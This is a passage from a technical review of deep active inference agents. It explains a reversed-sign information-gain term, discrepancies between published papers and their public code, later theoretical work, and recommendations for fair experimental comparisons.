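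A two-state example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent's plan gives a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the prior is (0.1, 0.9), and the sensor reveals nothing. The true information gain is zero. But $p(z\mid o)$ equals the prior, so the formula gives

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}=-2.54\text{ bits}.$$

In general, the formula equals the true expected information gain minus a penalty for this mismatch:

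$$\text{expected information gain}-\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid o,\pi)$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives when it starts from the agent's own prediction. The penalty disappears if the agent updates that prediction instead of a separate prior. The tables therefore show that the formula needs consistent beliefs, not that information gain is inherently unreliable.

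The team suggests that this problem could also explain why the agent favors "down". In a deep agent, the outputs of the encoder and the transition network differ most for actions the agent has rarely tried, so penalizing the mismatch would discourage the same actions as the reversed sign. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Differences between papers and code

Before building their own agent, Champion's team read the public code for earlier agents and found that some programs calculated something different from what the papers described. The examples below come from the longer account in the 2023 version of *Deconstructing deep active inference*.

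Millidge's formulas include a latent state, but the code leaves it out. In place of the belief-based term, the program appears to use the squared error of the predicted observation,

$$\sum_i\big(o_{t+1}[i]-\hat o_{t+1}[i]\big)^2.$$

If both distributions are Gaussians with variance 1, this is twice the KL divergence between them, so adding it to a cost penalises surprise. The team also notes a theoretical problem. When an agent sees the full state, expected free energy reduces to comparing predicted and preferred observations, with no separate information term. The program therefore combines the score for a partly hidden world with a model of a fully visible one.

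Van der Himst and Lanillos openly changed how the world model is trained, replacing the KL divergence between the encoder's belief and the transition network's prediction with the squared difference between the means of the two distributions. The two measures agree, apart from a constant factor, only if both distributions have a fixed variance of 1, but this agent's encoder learns its variances. If the means match but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, the squared difference is zero, while the KL divergence from the narrower distribution to the wider one is 1.8 nats. The training therefore doesn't directly teach the two networks to agree about uncertainty, which is a weakness in an agent that is supposed to act on its beliefs.

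#### The agent built by Fountas and colleagues

Champion's team calls this agent the most ambitious and complete of those they reviewed. They also found the most differences in this agent, but one of its designers told them that the public code was not the version used for the published experiments. The following differences may therefore not apply to the published results.

- The code reverses the sign of the state information gain, which turns the bonus into a penalty. For the two-room reading, it would make the score 0.53 bits worse instead of better.
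- To estimate model information gain, the code subtracts one entropy from another but calculates both from samples drawn in the same way. Their difference should average zero for every action, so the term adds noise and no curiosity.
- The paper describes tree search during training, but the code searches only during testing.
- In the paper, the agent samples one action and then plans again. In the code, it carries out a whole sequence, after removing pairs that cancel out, such as "left" followed by "right". Someone has to tell the program which actions cancel out.

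The team also lists different formulas for the precision factor $\omega$, but the two formulas they print are algebraically identical.

Champion's team objects to a step in the paper's derivation. Fountas and colleagues treat the latent state as independent of the model's parameters, both before and after an observation, without stating or proving this. The assumption is doubtful. If two versions of a transition network predict that an object will go to different places, knowing which version is right helps predict where the object will be. Champion's team derived the same term without the assumption, and their version is calculated slightly differently. They also point out that the agent treats its parameters as uncertain when it plans but as fixed numbers when it learns.

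Despite these problems, Champion's team found that this agent solves the sorting task, so the rebuild does not show that deep agents based on expected free energy cannot work. But the agent's success is poor evidence for information seeking, because the public program penalises state information gain and has no working estimate of model information gain. The program may succeed because of its preference term and tree search. It writes the reward into the top three rows of each image, predicts what those rows will show, and multiplies the resulting preference term by ten.

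The Animal-AI results are harder to assess. The public code no longer includes that environment, and Champion's team struggled to reproduce the results.

### Replies and later work

A search found no published reply from the designers of these agents and no independent reproduction of the rebuild with several random seeds, though Friston and Fountas gave feedback on the 2023 version, according to its acknowledgements. The 2024 version adds that other definitions of expected free energy are likely to behave better, but it does not test them.

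Later theory supports a correctly signed term more than it supports the substitute. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) applies active inference to a group of language models. Its experiments use a score that subtracts the expected information gain, and it credits the derivation to Champion and colleagues. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising expected free energy instead of maximising reward. It shows that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the best one available given what the agent knows, because the information term stands in for the later usefulness of information, which a term that penalises information could not do.

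The missing derivation that Champion and colleagues pointed out is a separate problem from the reversed sign. A correctly signed bonus can help an agent whether or not it follows from the free-energy principle, as one did for Nuijten and colleagues' agent in the T-maze.

### What should a convincing test report?

The 2024 version of *Deconstructing deep active inference* sets five requirements for future agents: all the main networks, a thorough mathematical treatment, code that matches the mathematics, public code, and the ability to solve tasks with large inputs such as images. Meeting these requirements would make an agent easier to check but would not ensure a fair comparison.

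A fair comparison should use several random seeds and report the result of every run, including those that break down. The text of the rebuild does not give the number of seeds. If an agent solves a task in 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of failing, but the chance that five runs all fail is only about 0.2%. An average can also hide a mixture of perfect runs and collapses, as in Millidge's CartPole experiments. The IC2 experiments would also benefit from more seeds, since they used three per reward, partly in purpose-built environments.

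The baselines should get as much tuning as the new agent, with the same number of trial settings and the same amount of experience. Default settings are easy to reproduce but may suit one algorithm better than another. Researchers should also report how performance changes with the weight on the information term, because testing only one weight can make a useless term look helpful or a useful term look harmful, depending on the weight chosen.

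The reward-only version should keep the same networks, planner and random exploration, and remove only the information term. The task should also hide something the agent can discover and use, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward. Otherwise a null result is hard to interpret. If the claim is about control, the experimenters should measure whether the hidden state became more stable.

Finally, researchers should release the exact code behind the published results, along with the environments and settings. They could include a short test that gives the program the two-room belief and one reading from the 90% sensor, then checks that the information term lowers the score by 0.53 bits.
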